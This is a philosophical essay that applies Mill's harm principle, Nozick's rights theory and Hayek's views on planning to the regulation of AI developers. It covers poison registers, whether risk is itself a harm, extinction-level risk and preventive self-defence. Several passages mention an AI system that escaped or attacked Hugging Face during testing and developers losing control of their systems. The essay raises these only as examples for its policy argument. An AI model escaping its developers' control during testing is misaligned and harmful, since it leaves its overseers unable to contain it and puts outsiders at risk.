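Mill's wording is more demanding in chapter IV, where he discusses drunkenness. When there is "a definite damage, or a definite risk of damage" to a person or the public, he says the case belongs to morality or law rather than liberty. He would not punish anyone simply for being drunk, but he would punish a policeman for being drunk on duty.

Nobody knows whether a burglar will strike while the policeman is drunk, or whose house it will be. So "definite" can't mean certain, and it doesn't require a victim anyone could name beforehand. The policeman has a particular duty to the public, and it is easy to explain how neglecting it exposes people to crime.

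Mill contrasts this with injury that is "merely contingent" or "constructive". A drinker may set a bad example, or leave the community slightly poorer by ruining his own health. Mill accepts that such effects can be real, but he thinks society can bear the inconvenience for the sake of freedom if the drinker breaks no specific duty to the public and causes no perceptible hurt to any identifiable person except himself.

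If people who rely on chatbots become lazier thinkers and their country becomes a little less productive, that is a constructive injury by this standard. A model poses a definite risk if tests show that it can supply the missing steps for a biological weapon. Loss of control is harder to classify because people disagree about how strong the evidence for it is. The passage is also an imperfect guide to any industry, since Mill was writing about conduct that mainly affects the person doing it.

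Mill never says how probable the damage must be. Brink suggests that the required probability should fall as the possible harm grows. This natural extension of Mill's principle would bring even an unlikely AI catastrophe within its scope.

### Trade as a social act

An AI company might object that regulating its products violates individual liberty, but Mill's discussion of trade weakens this objection. He calls trade "a social act" that falls within society's jurisdiction, because anyone who sells goods to the public affects other people's interests. Governments once fixed prices and regulated manufacturing on this ground. Mill thinks they were mistaken, but only because goods are cheaper and better when producers are free and buyers can go elsewhere. He treats free trade as a separate doctrine from individual liberty.

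Mill then asks how far the state should go to prevent the adulteration of goods, or to make employers protect workers in dangerous jobs. He still considers all restraint an evil in itself, and would leave people alone if other things were equal, but he calls it "in principle undeniable" that the state may control producers for these purposes. Essential Scholars' *Mill's Harm Principle* (2023) also concludes that Mill did not consider such regulations a violation of liberty.

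A rule that AI companies must test hacking models in a secure environment resembles a safety rule for a dangerous factory, except that it protects people outside the company rather than workers. The case for it is stronger because factory workers at least chose to take the job. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI could still have opposed such a rule as useless or too expensive, but Mill would have offered little support for the claim that it invaded the company's liberty.

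Mill objects, however, to laws that make a product impossible or difficult to obtain, and he does so on behalf of the buyer, not the producer or seller. His examples are the ban on importing opium into China, restrictions on the sale of poisons, and the Maine Law, which banned the sale of alcohol. A critic of AI rules who follows Mill should therefore worry less about AI companies than about the researchers, students and small businesses that cannot get a model.

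### The sale of poisons

Poison is Mill's main example of a product that buyers can use to kill other people, which makes it his closest parallel to an AI model that could help someone make a weapon. He considers several ways for the state to control the sale of poison and accepts only some of them.

A ban is the most drastic measure. In *On Liberty*, Mill would allow a ban on poison if people bought it only to commit murder. But people also want poison for innocent and useful purposes, and Mill says the state can't restrict murderers without restricting these buyers too. An AI model trained solely to design lethal germs would be like a poison used only for murder. A general-purpose model that could help with a weapon can also help with vaccines and homework, so Mill's argument counts against banning it.

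Unlike a pharmacist, who cannot sell arsenic that poisons only rats, an AI developer can train a model to refuse some requests and answer others. To the extent that this works, the state can restrict harmful uses without blocking most innocent ones. In practice, such safeguards may block some honest biologists and fail to stop some determined attackers, so they reduce Mill's difficulty without removing it.

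Mill accepts a compulsory warning label because the buyer "cannot wish not to know" that the thing is poisonous. The closest equivalent for AI is a disclosure duty, such as having to publish what testers found about a model's dangerous abilities. His reason covers only facts that customers would want for their own use, so reports meant for regulators or the general public have to rest on his broader view of safety rules for producers. In practice, a very detailed report on which weapons a model can help to build would also be useful to people who want to build them.

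Mill rejects a rule that every buyer of poison must have a doctor's certificate, because it would make poison sometimes impossible, and always expensive, to obtain for legitimate purposes. The nearest AI equivalent is prior approval of users, such as letting people ask a model about chemistry only if an institution vouches for them. Prior approval of the model itself is a looser match. It burdens the developer once instead of every customer, but if the regulator refuses, no customer gets the model. Mill objects to requiring a certificate "in all cases", which leaves room for requiring one for only a few of the most dangerous capabilities.

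Mill's remarks on pubs are a better guide to licences for developers. He would let only people "of known or vouched-for respectability" sell drink for consumption on the premises, because offences against society are especially likely to start there. The authorities could regulate opening hours, and could withdraw the licence if breaches of the peace kept happening because the landlord allowed them or was unable to prevent them. But he opposes limiting the number of pubs to make drink harder to get, since that treats working people like children. An AI licence that a company could lose through repeated safety failures would resemble the arrangement he accepts, while one meant to keep models scarce would resemble the limit on pubs, unless the number of models was itself a danger to outsiders.

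### The register of buyers

Mill favours a register of poison sales. He takes the idea from Jeremy Bentham, who used the phrase "preappointed evidence" for evidence that the law requires people to create in advance, such as the signatures and witnesses on a contract. The seller would ask what the poison was for and record the answer, along with the time of the sale, the buyer's name and address, and the quality and quantity sold. If the buyer had no prescription, the law might also require a third person to be present. Mill thinks these formalities would hardly hinder an honest buyer but would make it much harder to misuse the poison without detection.

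The identity checks that Stout proposes are close to a modern version of Mill's register. A company that runs a model on its own computers can also record what each customer asks for. If it publishes the model for anyone to download, it can record who downloads it directly but not who receives a copy afterwards. People can copy and use the model indefinitely, unlike a packet of arsenic, which eventually runs out.

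A register of questions would also be more intrusive than a pharmacist's ledger. People ask chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and politics, and Mill gives thought and discussion stronger protection than he gives trade. In a passage that Brink quotes, Mill would let a newspaper print the opinion that corn dealers starve the poor, but would allow someone to be punished for voicing it to an angry mob outside a dealer's house. Instructions for making a weapon are not opinions, and a register that recorded only requests for them would be easier to defend on Mill's terms than one that recorded every question.

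The register has a more serious weakness against catastrophe, because it works mainly by making criminals afraid of being caught. That fear may stop a man who wants to poison his uncle for an inheritance, but it will not stop someone who is willing to die in his own attack, and tracing the culprit does little for the victims of an engineered pandemic. A court also can't punish the killer of a million people a million times as severely as the killer of one, just as it can't collect more in damages from a company than the company owns.

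Mill calls the register the only method he can see that would hinder poisoners without seriously burdening other buyers. He does not discuss a product with many innocent uses that could also kill a million people. He weighs the burdens of control against the harm it prevents, so a follower could accept heavier restrictions on such a product. But the poisons passage itself supports only labels and registers, and anyone who cites it for more needs a further argument.

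### The unsafe bridge

Mill's next example seems at first to be an argument against restricting uncertain dangers. A man is about to cross a bridge known to be unsafe, and there is no time to warn him. Mill says anyone may seize him and turn him back, because he does not want to fall into the river. But if the bridge might not collapse, others should warn him and let him decide, unless he is a child, delirious or too agitated to think properly.

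Mill would let the man cross the bridge because nobody else can judge whether his motive is worth the risk to him. If he wants to drive a heavy wagon across while a family is camping underneath, his motive is no longer enough to justify crossing, because his mistake would also harm the family. Mill requires "free, voluntary, and undeceived consent" before he treats conduct that affects others as a person's own business. The bridge example therefore doesn't show, as an opponent of AI rules might conclude, that the state may only warn people about a danger that is not certain.

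The bridge example therefore applies to a company that uses an unreliable AI system for its own accounts, knowing the risk, but not to a hospital patient whom someone else's system may harm. Whether the state may protect the patient depends on Mill's passages about damage to others.

### Powers to prevent and powers to punish

Mill calls taking precautions against crime one of the undisputed functions of government. He adds that the power to prevent crime is "far more liable to be abused" than the power to punish it, because officials could say of nearly any legitimate freedom, "and fairly too", that it makes some crime easier. He is concerned about true claims of this kind as well as invented ones. For example, it is true that cars help bank robbers escape and that locked doors help people conceal their crimes.

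General-purpose AI is especially exposed to this kind of argument because a system that helps with almost all work will also help with almost all crime. An official with a general power to prevent AI-assisted crime could therefore find a reason to restrict nearly any use. Glod, in *Mill’s Applications of the Harm Principle*, written for a libertarian website, warns that restraining people over the remotest chance of harm would probably do more harm than it prevented. But he treats drunk driving differently. Some libertarians would charge a drunk driver only after a crash, whereas Glod sees a difference in kind between being drunk at home and being drunk at the wheel.

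One of Mill's answers is to tie the restriction to a person's record. He would leave ordinary drunkards alone but let the law penalise a man for getting drunk if he had an earlier conviction for drunken violence. A similar AI rule would place extra restrictions on a customer who had tried to misuse a model, or on a developer whose systems had escaped during testing. It would do nothing about a disaster caused by a customer or developer with no such record.

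Glod notes that Mill wanted power spread as widely as efficiency allowed, but wanted central government to gather information and send it out. An office that collected reports of AI accidents and shared the lessons with every developer would fit this advice better than one that decided how each developer should work.

### When someone else does the damage

Mill scholars disagree about whether the harm principle applies to people who are only indirectly involved in a harm, such as a developer whose model someone else misuses. Much of their evidence comes from Mill's objections to Victorian laws on prostitution.

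Mill opposed the Contagious Diseases Acts, which allowed the authorities to examine women suspected of prostitution and detain those who were infected. Mark Tunick argues in *J.S. Mill's Puzzling Position on Prostitution and his Harm Principle* (2023) that Mill did so because the male client, not the prostitute, infected the innocent wife. On Tunick's reading, the state may coerce only the proximate cause of a harm, the person whose conduct leads to it without someone else's voluntary act in between. For example, if a man shoots at someone who flees into the path of a truck, the shooter is responsible for the injury. But if the driver could easily have stopped and chose to hit the victim, the driver is responsible instead.

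This reading favours AI developers in cases of misuse, since the attacker's choice comes between the model and the victim. But developers could still be regulated. Tunick accepts that Mill would regulate sellers of poison, whose customers also make their own choices, because selling is a social act. This reading also doesn't protect developers in an accident such as the Hugging Face attack, which no outside user started. A developer could try to argue that its AI system was the intervening party, but it would be odd if losing control of the system excused the developer from responsibility for that loss of control.

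A reply to Tunick, *J. S. Mill on Harm Prevention*, points out that Mill did not rule out examining the women, so long as the law examined the men too. Mill also wanted the law to act more vigorously against people who bought stolen goods, because professional thieves could not make a living without them. The drunken policeman is another example of someone who makes other people's crimes possible, since burglars do the stealing. If Mill would restrain these people, he could also restrain a developer whose model made an attack possible. The comparison with buyers of stolen goods is unflattering to developers, since most do not want their customers to commit crimes. The policeman is a closer comparison because he does not want burglaries either.

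Some scholars go further and read Mill as allowing any interference that prevents harm, even with people who did nothing to cause it. This reading helps explain why he would compel people to give evidence in court or save a drowning person. Applied to AI, it could support requiring a careful company to share its safety methods with a careless rival, or requiring chip sellers to report large orders. It gives the state the most power of any reading, so a reader who shares Mill's worry about preventive power has some reason to prefer a narrower one.

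### What counts as harm

Scholars also disagree about what Mill means by harm. *Place of the Liberty of Thought and Discussion in On Liberty* describes three readings. The broadest, which the philosopher Piers Norris Turner defends, counts any bad consequence as harm, including a busybody's displeasure. Another counts setbacks to a person's interests, and the strictest counts only violations of rights or damage to certain protected interests.

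The choice of reading matters a great deal for complaints about lost jobs or the mere existence of talking machines. On Turner's reading, even annoyance at a chatbot is a harm, although the state may still have good reasons to ignore it. On the strictest reading, the translator who lost her customers suffered no harm, because she had no right to them. *J. S. Mill on Harm Prevention* takes a middle position, that her loss is a harm but society does better to allow it. The choice hardly matters for catastrophe, since death in an epidemic or a power failure counts as harm on all three readings.

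### Is a risk itself a harm?

A developer might take a reckless gamble with a dangerous model and nothing go wrong. Bowen (2022), in *‘But You Could Have Hurt Me!’*, discusses a simpler case, in which a woman plays Russian roulette with a gun pointed at her sleeping housemate. The gun does not fire, and she never does it again. Bowen thinks that what she did matters morally, but that the risk was not itself a harm, or that such risks are harmful only in a small range of cases. He uses the common definition that an event harms someone if it leaves her worse off than she would otherwise have been. The housemate may be frightened and buy a lock if she learns what happened, but those are later effects.

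In *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, Rowe (2021) reaches a similar conclusion, though he allows that imposing a risk may still be wrong. In one of his examples, a lottery machine with twenty balls fires a gun at a man named Adam if it draws number 13. Suppose a perfect predictor knows that 13 will not come up. A guardian who also knew this and cared only about Adam's interests would pay to spare him a real harm, but would pay nothing to remove this risk.

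Stefánsson, in *How a pure risk of harm can itself be a harm*, replies that the example depends on what probability means. He defines objective probability as the degree of belief of an ideal reasoner who knows all the relevant facts. If perfect prediction is possible, Adam was never at risk and the example proves nothing. Otherwise, he faces a real risk that can set back his interest in safety even if he is unaware of it, just as dangerous heat can make it unsafe for a runner to go out.

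On this view, a developer could harm everyone alive by creating a dangerous system that never caused any trouble. But no court has the ideal reasoner's knowledge, so the harm would be hard to prove. Another approach measures risk by how often similar cases end badly, which works for heart attacks but not for a catastrophe without precedent.

Other accounts make the harm depend on the people at risk. Zhou, in *Undesirably risky affairs*, argues that people can suffer harm from risks they do not want, while acknowledging that most scholars do not count exposure to risk as harm. On Zhou's view, a new model might harm people who dread it without harming those who welcome it. *On the Harm of Imposing Risk of Harm* argues more narrowly that risk harms people only through its consequences, such as distress. An awkward implication is that a developer does less harm by keeping the danger secret.

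Mill's principle applies whichever side of this debate is right, because he allows the use of power to prevent harm and explicitly includes the probability of harm. Stopping the woman before she pulls the trigger is justified as a way of preventing her housemate's death, even if the chamber later turns out to have been empty. As *J. S. Mill on Harm Prevention* explains, the law may have to forbid a whole type of action that tends to cause harm, even though some instances are harmless. The debate matters more after the danger has passed. If risk is itself a harm, a developer that took a risk and caused no damage may still owe something to the people it endangered. Otherwise, those people need some other ground for complaint, such as a right not to have others gamble with their lives.

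## What Nozick and other rights theorists say about risk

Mill weighs the harm a restriction prevents against the harm it does. Natural rights theorists first ask whether the person being restricted was violating anyone's rights. If not, they hold that a benefit to the public does not make the restriction just. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) defends a minimal state that does little more than protect people against force, theft and fraud and enforce contracts. He holds that such a state has only the rights individuals transfer to it. It may therefore stop an AI company from taking a risk only if the people at risk could rightfully have stopped the company themselves.

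The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* traces these rights to the separateness of persons. Each person has only one life, and a gain to someone else does not compensate her for a loss. Rights are therefore side constraints, meaning limits on what people may do to one another in pursuit of any goal, however good. An AI developer cannot justify violating a stranger's rights by pointing to diseases its models may cure in other people. A regulator likewise may not override the developer's rights just because the public would be better off.

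### Paying after a boundary crossing

Breaking someone's arm, taking his car and dropping soot on his washing are all boundary crossings. A crossing is permissible if the person consents to it, as a boxer consents to being hit when he agrees to a match. In chapter 4 of his book, Nozick asks whether people may also cross a boundary without consent if they compensate the victim. He defines full compensation as enough to leave the victim no worse off than if the crossing had never happened.

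Nozick objects to such a system even if compensation is always full, partly because of how it divides the gains. Suppose a company would pay up to $100 to use a man's land for a day, and he would accept $60. If they negotiated, they might settle on any price in between. If the company may simply use the land and compensate him afterwards, it pays $60 and keeps the whole $40 gain. Nobody has shown that the company deserves all of it, and the best way to find a fair price is to let the two sides bargain.

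Nozick's other main reason for forbidding some boundary crossings, even when victims would be compensated, is fear. A man who hears that a neighbour slipped, broke an arm and collected $2,000 in damages might think the neighbour lucky. But if a stranger warned the man that he might break his arm in the next month and pay him $2,000 for it, the man would spend the month afraid. An attacker could pay his victim extra for the fear, but many people he never attacked would have been just as frightened and would get nothing. The public therefore has an interest in forbidding assault outright. This reason does not apply to every crossing, since Nozick says he would not be afraid if someone might take his car and compensate him fully.

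Fear is an awkward basis for prohibiting something, because people may get used to what they fear. People who grew up among random assaults might learn to tolerate them, and Nozick admits that his explanation based on fear would then not go very deep. By the same reasoning, people who had grown used to living with dangerous AI would lose part of their case against it.

Some of Nozick's reasons do not depend on anyone's feelings. Someone who crosses other people's boundaries at will and compensates them afterwards uses them as means to his own ends, and may be unable to pay. Some injuries may also be impossible to compensate, so a rule that permits crossings only with full compensation would ban any crossing that causes them.

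### Crossings without permission

Nozick also rejects the opposite rule, which would punish every boundary crossing that lacks prior consent. People sometimes cross boundaries by accident, so under this rule even the most careful person could not be sure of avoiding punishment. Someone who knows that he may cross a boundary can't always ask first. He may not know whose boundary it will be, or he may be unable to reach the person, who could be spending six months in a monastery under a vow of silence. If the act does a lot of good, frightens nobody and earns enough to cover the damage, a ban would lose its benefits.

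An important condition of this exception for AI is that something other than the victim's refusal must prevent an agreement. The exception can cover the man in the monastery, who might have agreed, but not someone who has refused. Nozick adds that a marginal benefit does not justify going ahead without consent, though he has no precise rule for how large the benefit must be.

### The missing threshold

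Breaking another person's arm plainly crosses a boundary, but it is harder to say whether creating a small chance of a broken arm does too. Nozick considers counting the risky act as a violation when its expected harm reaches some fixed value.

The natural-rights tradition holds that stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights, so the threshold at which expected harm violates someone's rights can't be more than a penny. If a death counts as a loss of $10 million, a one in a billion chance of death is an expected loss of a penny, and much ordinary driving might violate someone's rights. A threshold high enough to permit the driving would also permit small thefts. Nozick finds it hard to imagine a principled way for the tradition to draw the line. He suggests that a better theory might sort risky acts by something other than probability, but he knows of no satisfactory one.

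Small risks also add up. If 1,000 activities each have a one in a million chance of killing a passer-by, their combined chance is about one in 1,000. None of them alone would frighten anyone, and banning them all would be too strict, so somebody has to choose which may continue. A train may endanger a passer-by as much as a game of Russian roulette with enough empty chambers, but a society might permit the train and forbid the game because the train is more valuable.

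But that choice requires some central authority, and Nozick argues that without a state no person or group is entitled to make it. The people taking the risks could agree to share out a limited number of permits, but each would gain by staying out of the agreement while the others held back. Frontier developers would face the same temptation under an agreement to slow down.

Nozick argues that without a clear line between acceptable and unacceptable risks, the law could forbid a risky act, permit it if the person compensates anyone he injures, or permit it if he compensates everyone he endangers. Compensating everyone endangered would be fairest, but calculating and making the payments would be enormously expensive. The legal scholar Charles Fried proposed a cheaper arrangement, in which each person may impose the normal risks of life on others and accepts theirs in return. Nozick objects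 that this is unfair to children who die from such risks before they can impose any themselves.

### A project that might kill everyone

Suppose an AI company plans to run a system that has a one in 1,000 chance of killing everyone. Everyone is a potential victim and nobody can move away, so everyone could be afraid. But Nozick notes that people may not fear an unlikely harm that would terrify them if it were certain, and many people do not fear AI at all. The argument for a ban based on fear is therefore only as strong as the fear people feel.

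A better reason is that no one could be compensated after an extinction, which is true whatever people feel. For ordinary deadly risks, Nozick describes how people could benefit from compensation they would not live to collect. They could sell the right to it in advance, and the buyer would collect if they died. In an extinction, the buyer and everyone at the company would die too, so the right would be worthless. Compensation would have to be paid in advance, as Soares proposed.

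The company could not get everyone's consent either, mainly because many adults would refuse. Reaching eight billion people would also be very expensive, and small children could not give a meaningful answer. The company knows who the victims would be, so it cannot claim not to know whom to ask. Nozick's exception for victims whom nobody can ask does not cover adults who would refuse. Fried's exchange of risks does not help the company much, because motorists endanger one another about equally, whereas hardly anyone outside the industry could impose a comparable risk on an AI company.

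The company might reply that everyone will share in the benefits of AI. Nozick answers a similar argument in his next chapter by saying that someone who throws books into other people's houses cannot then demand payment for them. If people do not owe money for benefits they did not request, they can hardly be obliged to accept a risk of death in return for them.

The AI system differs from Soares's example of planes flying over houses partly in the size of the risk. Suppose that 100,000 flights pass over 100,000 houses each year, and that one flight in 10 million crashes into a house, with each house equally likely to be hit. Each household then faces a yearly chance of one in 10 million. The AI system's risk of one in 1,000 is 10,000 times as large. A plane crash also leaves the courts, the insurers and nearly all of the neighbourhood in place, so the injured and the bereaved can still be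 compensated.

Nozick's own discussion of airports is about noise. He would let a noisy service continue if passengers gained more than the neighbours lost, and he thinks those who benefit should pay for soundproofing and for any remaining fall in house values. One could naturally treat the slight risk of a crash in much the same way, and let the planes fly as long as the airline pays for any damage.

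The argument also needs a threshold. If the AI system's chance of killing everyone were only one in 10 billion, each person would be in far less danger from it than from the aircraft. A utilitarian could still object because eight billion lives are at stake. Nozick cannot add up everyone's complaints, because he thinks that rights belong to separate persons. It may be worse for someone to die along with her children and everything she cares about than to die alone, and that would justify a lower threshold for extinction. But the risk must still become a violation somewhere between one in 10 billion and one in 1,000, and Nozick does not say where.

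### When a ban requires compensation

If the state did forbid the project, the company might demand compensation. Nozick considers a driver with epilepsy, who might drive all his life without hurting anyone. Other people stop him from driving for their own safety, and in a society that depends on cars he has to pay for taxis or a chauffeur. Nozick's principle of compensation covers people like him, who are "disadvantaged by being forbidden to do actions that only might harm others". Those who impose the ban must compensate them for the disadvantages "foisted upon them in order to provide security for the others".

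The principle protects the person who takes the risk, whereas ordinary compensation goes to the victim of a boundary crossing. But it does not protect every risk-taker. Someone who stops another person from playing Russian roulette on him owes that person nothing, and neither do neighbours who stop a manufacturer from using an efficient but dangerous process. Nozick defines a disadvantage as a position worse than the normal one. Almost everyone drives, so a person who may not drive is disadvantaged. The manufacturer has lost only his most profitable option and can still earn a living by safe methods, as others do.

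An AI developer would usually be in the manufacturer's position. A ban on a dangerous training run might cost it $50 billion in profit, but the public would owe it nothing if it could still sell its existing models. A researcher with no other way to earn a living might have a claim, since Nozick says such a person should perhaps receive some compensation. Some ordinary users might also have a claim if AI became as necessary as cars and the law denied it to people considered especially dangerous. Even then, the public would have to compensate them only for the disadvantage, which could be much less than their total loss.

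The developer also could not charge whatever its restraint was worth to other people. Nozick compares paying someone not to harm you with paying a protection racket, whose customers would be just as well off if the racketeers did not exist. Humanity might be willing to pay trillions of dollars to avoid extinction, but a company would not earn that money by giving up a project that threatened human survival.

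Nozick argues that the public's right to stop the driver may depend on compensating him. He thus rejects the view that the public must either have a right to stop him without payment or have no right to stop him at all. Requiring compensation discourages trivial bans, because people will not pay for a ban if the extra safety is worth less to them than the compensation. He concedes that he has left the principle somewhat fuzzy.

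Nozick is less decided about people who could not pay for the damage they might cause. He thinks a society that forbade every uninsured risk would not be very free, but he also asks why some people should "have to bear the costs of others' freedom". He holds that companies in a minimal state would have unlimited liability towards outsiders, and he expects them to buy insurance to cover it. That would not solve the problem of a company that cannot afford the damages.

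### The strict view of aggression

Many libertarians think that Nozick went wrong when he let risk justify force. On the strictest reading of the non-aggression principle, someone who merely creates a risk has neither used nor threatened force. The economist Murray Rothbard, a free-market anarchist whose ideas Nozick was trying to answer, wrote that once people may use force against "risky" activities, "the sky is the limit". The philosopher Jared Warren, who quotes Rothbard with approval, argues in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick’s Attempt to Justify the State* (2026) that a natural-rights theorist should doubt whether any state is legitimate.

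The strict view has a good deal in its favour. Almost every activity makes some harm more likely, and even Nozick could find no principled line between acceptable and unacceptable risks. If risk alone justified stopping people, those with the most power would probably decide which risks were too great, and many of the people they stopped would never have hurt anyone. The strict view also allows self-defence before anyone is hurt. Warren would permit it once someone begins an aggressive action. He contrasts an armed robber trying to enter a house with a group of known robbers meeting for pizza. Both make a robbery more likely, but only the armed robber has begun an attack. Warren relies on the everyday idea of aggression and refuses to define it by a level of probability.

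By this test, a company that trains an AI model has not attacked or threatened anyone, and it has no wish to harm its customers. The state could arrest a person who used the model against a power station, and the victims could seek compensation, but the state could not make the company test the model beforehand.

Critics of the strict view argue that a theory of rights has to deal with risk. If rights forbid all risk to others, nobody may drive a car or run a railway. The left-wing anarchist Robert Paul Wolff, whom Warren also quotes, joked that people with such strict rights would be "unable to lift a finger". But a theory that permits every risk would let a man play Russian roulette on sleeping strangers as long as the gun does not fire. A strict libertarian can reply that aiming a loaded gun at someone and pulling the trigger is an attack, however many chambers are empty. This explains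 the difference between the gun and the train better than probability does, because the gun is aimed at someone and the train is not.

The reply is less convincing when nobody intends harm, as when someone drives home drunk or a scientist grows a lethal virus in a badly sealed laboratory for research. Warren concedes in a note that his test would not obviously cover drunk driving or dangerous science experiments. Training a powerful AI system is more like a dangerous experiment than a robbery, so it is unclear what the strict view implies about it.

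Some strict theorists make an exception for an imminent catastrophe. Warren imagines a Professor Evil whose machine will destroy reality at the press of a button, and reports that natural-rights theorists disagree about whether such cases justify an exception. He would permit killing a mad scientist to save the world, but not torturing an innocent child. Nozick leaves open whether people may violate rights to avoid "catastrophic moral horror". Unlike Professor Evil, an AI developer does not want a disaster and may well never cause one. Anyone who would treat the two alike has to explain why an unintended and uncertain danger justifies force.

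### Self-defence before the danger strikes

Nozick offers such an explanation when he discusses preventive war. Suppose a country is about to switch on a new device that might conquer its neighbour or do nothing. The neighbour is permitted to attack first, or to threaten an attack unless the country dismantles the device within two days. Nozick considers devices with a 50%, 20% and 5% chance of success. He says a country could even defend itself against a rival spinning a roulette wheel with a 2.5% chance of inflicting the damage of war. But it is not permitted to attack a rival merely for building up its army, even if the chance of an eventual war is the same.

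Once the device is running, the harm can happen without its makers doing anything more, whereas a country that is arming itself can still choose peace. Nozick concludes that nobody may forbid an act merely because it makes later wrongdoing easier, if the act is harmless without a further decision to do wrong.

An AI system that might escape during a test resembles the device, because it could cause harm without another human decision. Misuse is closer to another of Nozick's examples, someone publishing the plans of bank alarm systems. As he first states it, the principle would protect the publisher, since the burglars still have to decide to rob the bank. A developer whose model had many legitimate uses could ask for the same protection.

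Nozick thinks a person can still be responsible for a wrong that someone else later commits, and that the wrongdoer's responsibility does not reduce the first person's. But he is writing about people who persuade others to do wrong, and few AI developers do that.

The principle also makes it harder to justify stopping a company just because it is becoming powerful. Nozick considers the objection that by the time a stronger party does wrong, it may be too late to resist. He accepts that people may have to leave the harmless early stages alone, even if this leaves them less able to resist later. On this view, those who want to halt AI development before anyone builds a system that nobody can stop would have to show that the early stages are already dangerous. The attack on Hugging Face during testing gives them some evidence.

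On Nozick's account, people may use more force in self-defence when they face greater harm, and they may defend themselves even against someone who is not responsible for his actions. A developer's good intentions would therefore not rule out using force against it. But people may use no more force than they need to repel the danger. If a more secure testing site would be enough, self-defence would not justify shutting the developer down.

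### Warren's criticism and the replies

Stopping someone who has attacked nobody is a boundary crossing, but Nozick holds that it violates no rights if the risk the person poses is serious enough and they receive any compensation that is due. Warren thinks this exception gradually turns rights into one more item in a cost-benefit calculation. Small changes in what counts as an acceptable risk would then greatly change what the state may do. He finds support in Nozick's later work. In 1989 Nozick called his earlier libertarian position "seriously inadequate" and accepted taxes for social programmes, although in 2001 he said rumours of his deviation from libertarianism were "much exaggerated".

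Warren objects most strongly to the use of force against unknown risks. In Nozick's account, the state grows out of a private agency that protects its clients. The agency may stop outsiders from using punishment methods on its clients that it knows are unreliable or knows too little about. Nozick bases this on a more general rule. If a person knows that an act would violate someone's rights unless some condition holds, he may not act until he has made sure, from the best feasible position, that it does. For example, a demolition crew must make sure a building is empty before blowing it up.

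Under a similar rule for AI, a developer would have to show that it could control its system before running it, without the public first having to prove the danger. Warren believes that a power to stop people because of unknown risks would be almost unlimited. But the rule is narrower than he suggests, because it applies only to people who know what will happen if the condition fails, as the demolition crew knows that the explosion would kill anyone inside. Many AI developers doubt that a system outside their control would kill anyone, so the rule would not settle their dispute with people who expect it to kill everyone.

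Another criticism, made by the libertarian anarchist Randy Barnett in 1977, is that paying compensation cannot make an aggression permissible, even though paying a price can make an exchange permissible. Warren thinks this partly misreads Nozick, who never said that payment excuses every violation. In comments to Warren, the philosopher Eric Mack goes further and objects that Barnett assumes what he has to prove, which is that a compensated ban on a risky activity violates someone's rights.

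Warren replies that nobody can find a fair price for the compensation without a voluntary exchange. This is a serious problem for a ban that puts people out of work. It matters less for a large AI company with other profitable business, because Nozick would not require any compensation for it.

Warren also notes that, since Nozick wrote, more rights theorists have accepted a right against exposure to risks of harm. These theorists still have to specify which risks are too small to count, since otherwise every motorist would wrong every pedestrian they pass. Warren opposes theories that define rights by the size and probability of harms.

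According to Mack, Nozick first treats rights as boundaries that others may not cross without permission, and later as boundaries that others may cross if they pay compensation. The two views have much the same implications for a project that might kill everyone, once the risk is large enough to count, because nobody could pay compensation afterwards. For smaller disasters, a developer with enough insurance could go ahead under the second view, but under the first it would still need permission from the people it endangered.

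## What Hayek allows the state to forbid

Mill and Nozick are mainly useful for deciding which harms justify a law, while Hayek writes more about the form the law should take. His two best-known political books both describe safety rules he would accept, even though people who call AI safety rules central planning usually cite him.

### Poisons, smoke and felled forests

In *The Road to Serfdom*, Hayek (1944) uses "planning" to mean the central direction of all economic activity according to a single plan, which would replace competition. He objects to this, but not to planning in the ordinary sense of thinking ahead. He argues that the state should plan for competition by designing laws that help it work well, and he warns readers not to mistake this for a dogmatic belief in leaving things alone.

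Competition requires that people be free to produce, buy and sell at any price they can agree on. If the state fixes prices or quantities, prices stop responding to changes in circumstances and no longer guide people reliably. But Hayek allows the state to restrict methods of production, for example by banning certain poisonous substances, requiring special precautions in their use, or limiting working hours. He calls such measures "fully compatible with the preservation of competition".

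The restrictions must affect all potential producers equally, and the state must not use them as an indirect way of controlling prices or quantities. If a restriction meets both conditions, Hayek says, the only question is whether its advantages exceed its costs to society. Suppose a ban on a poisonous dye adds $2 to the cost of each of the million coats a country makes every year. If the ban prevents 50 deaths a year, it costs $40,000 for each life saved and is clearly worthwhile. If it prevents one death every 50 years, it costs $100 million for each life saved, and the money would probably do more good elsewhere.

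Hayek says private property works well only if an owner benefits from all the useful services of his property and suffers for all the damage it causes to other people. Sometimes no legal arrangement can bring this about, as with deforestation, some methods of farming, and the smoke and noise of factories, which affect people who never agreed to put up with them for a payment. In such cases, he says, the state has to find a substitute for the price mechanism, and he accepts direct regulation as one. But he adds that this is no reason to suppress competition where it can work.

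Hayek's passage on poisons is closer to AI than his passage on smoke, because a factory that handles poison carelessly may happen to hurt nobody, and Hayek would still let the state require precautions.

### The knowledge problem

Hayek's knowledge problem concerns knowledge of the circumstances of a particular time and place, such as which of a farmer's fields is likely to flood, or whether a tailor's customers would accept a cheaper cloth. These facts are scattered among millions of people and change constantly, so no central office could collect them all and pass them on in time. Hayek concedes that planning would be easy if one board could survey all the relevant facts. Because it cannot, the people who know the facts have to make the decisions, and something has to coordinate those decisions.

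Prices let people adjust to a shortage without knowing what caused it. Suppose a copper mine floods and the price of copper rises from $10 to $12 a kilogram. A roofer who can use zinc switches to it, a plumber switches to plastic pipe, and a cable maker with no good substitute pays the extra $2. A planning office would have to ask every user of copper what they could use instead, and many of the answers would be out of date before it had compiled them.

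The price of copper carries this information because everyone who takes a kilogram has to pay for it. Nobody pays for the damage that factory smoke does to the neighbours, so no price reflects it. Each household knows what the smoke does to its washing and lungs, but no transaction brings that knowledge together. The price of an AI subscription reflects the cost of chips, electricity and salaries, but it reflects the danger to a hospital patient only to the extent that the developer expects to pay for the harm.

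The knowledge problem therefore gives no reason to think that markets set the right level of risk for outsiders, but that does not mean officials can. In a footnote to *The Constitution of Liberty*, Hayek (1960) considers activities whose full costs are not reflected in market prices. He allows that the state might impose a special charge on everyone who engages in them, much as Pigou had proposed. But he thinks such cases matter little in practice because the state can rarely measure the missing cost, and he notes that Pigou himself had come to admit this.

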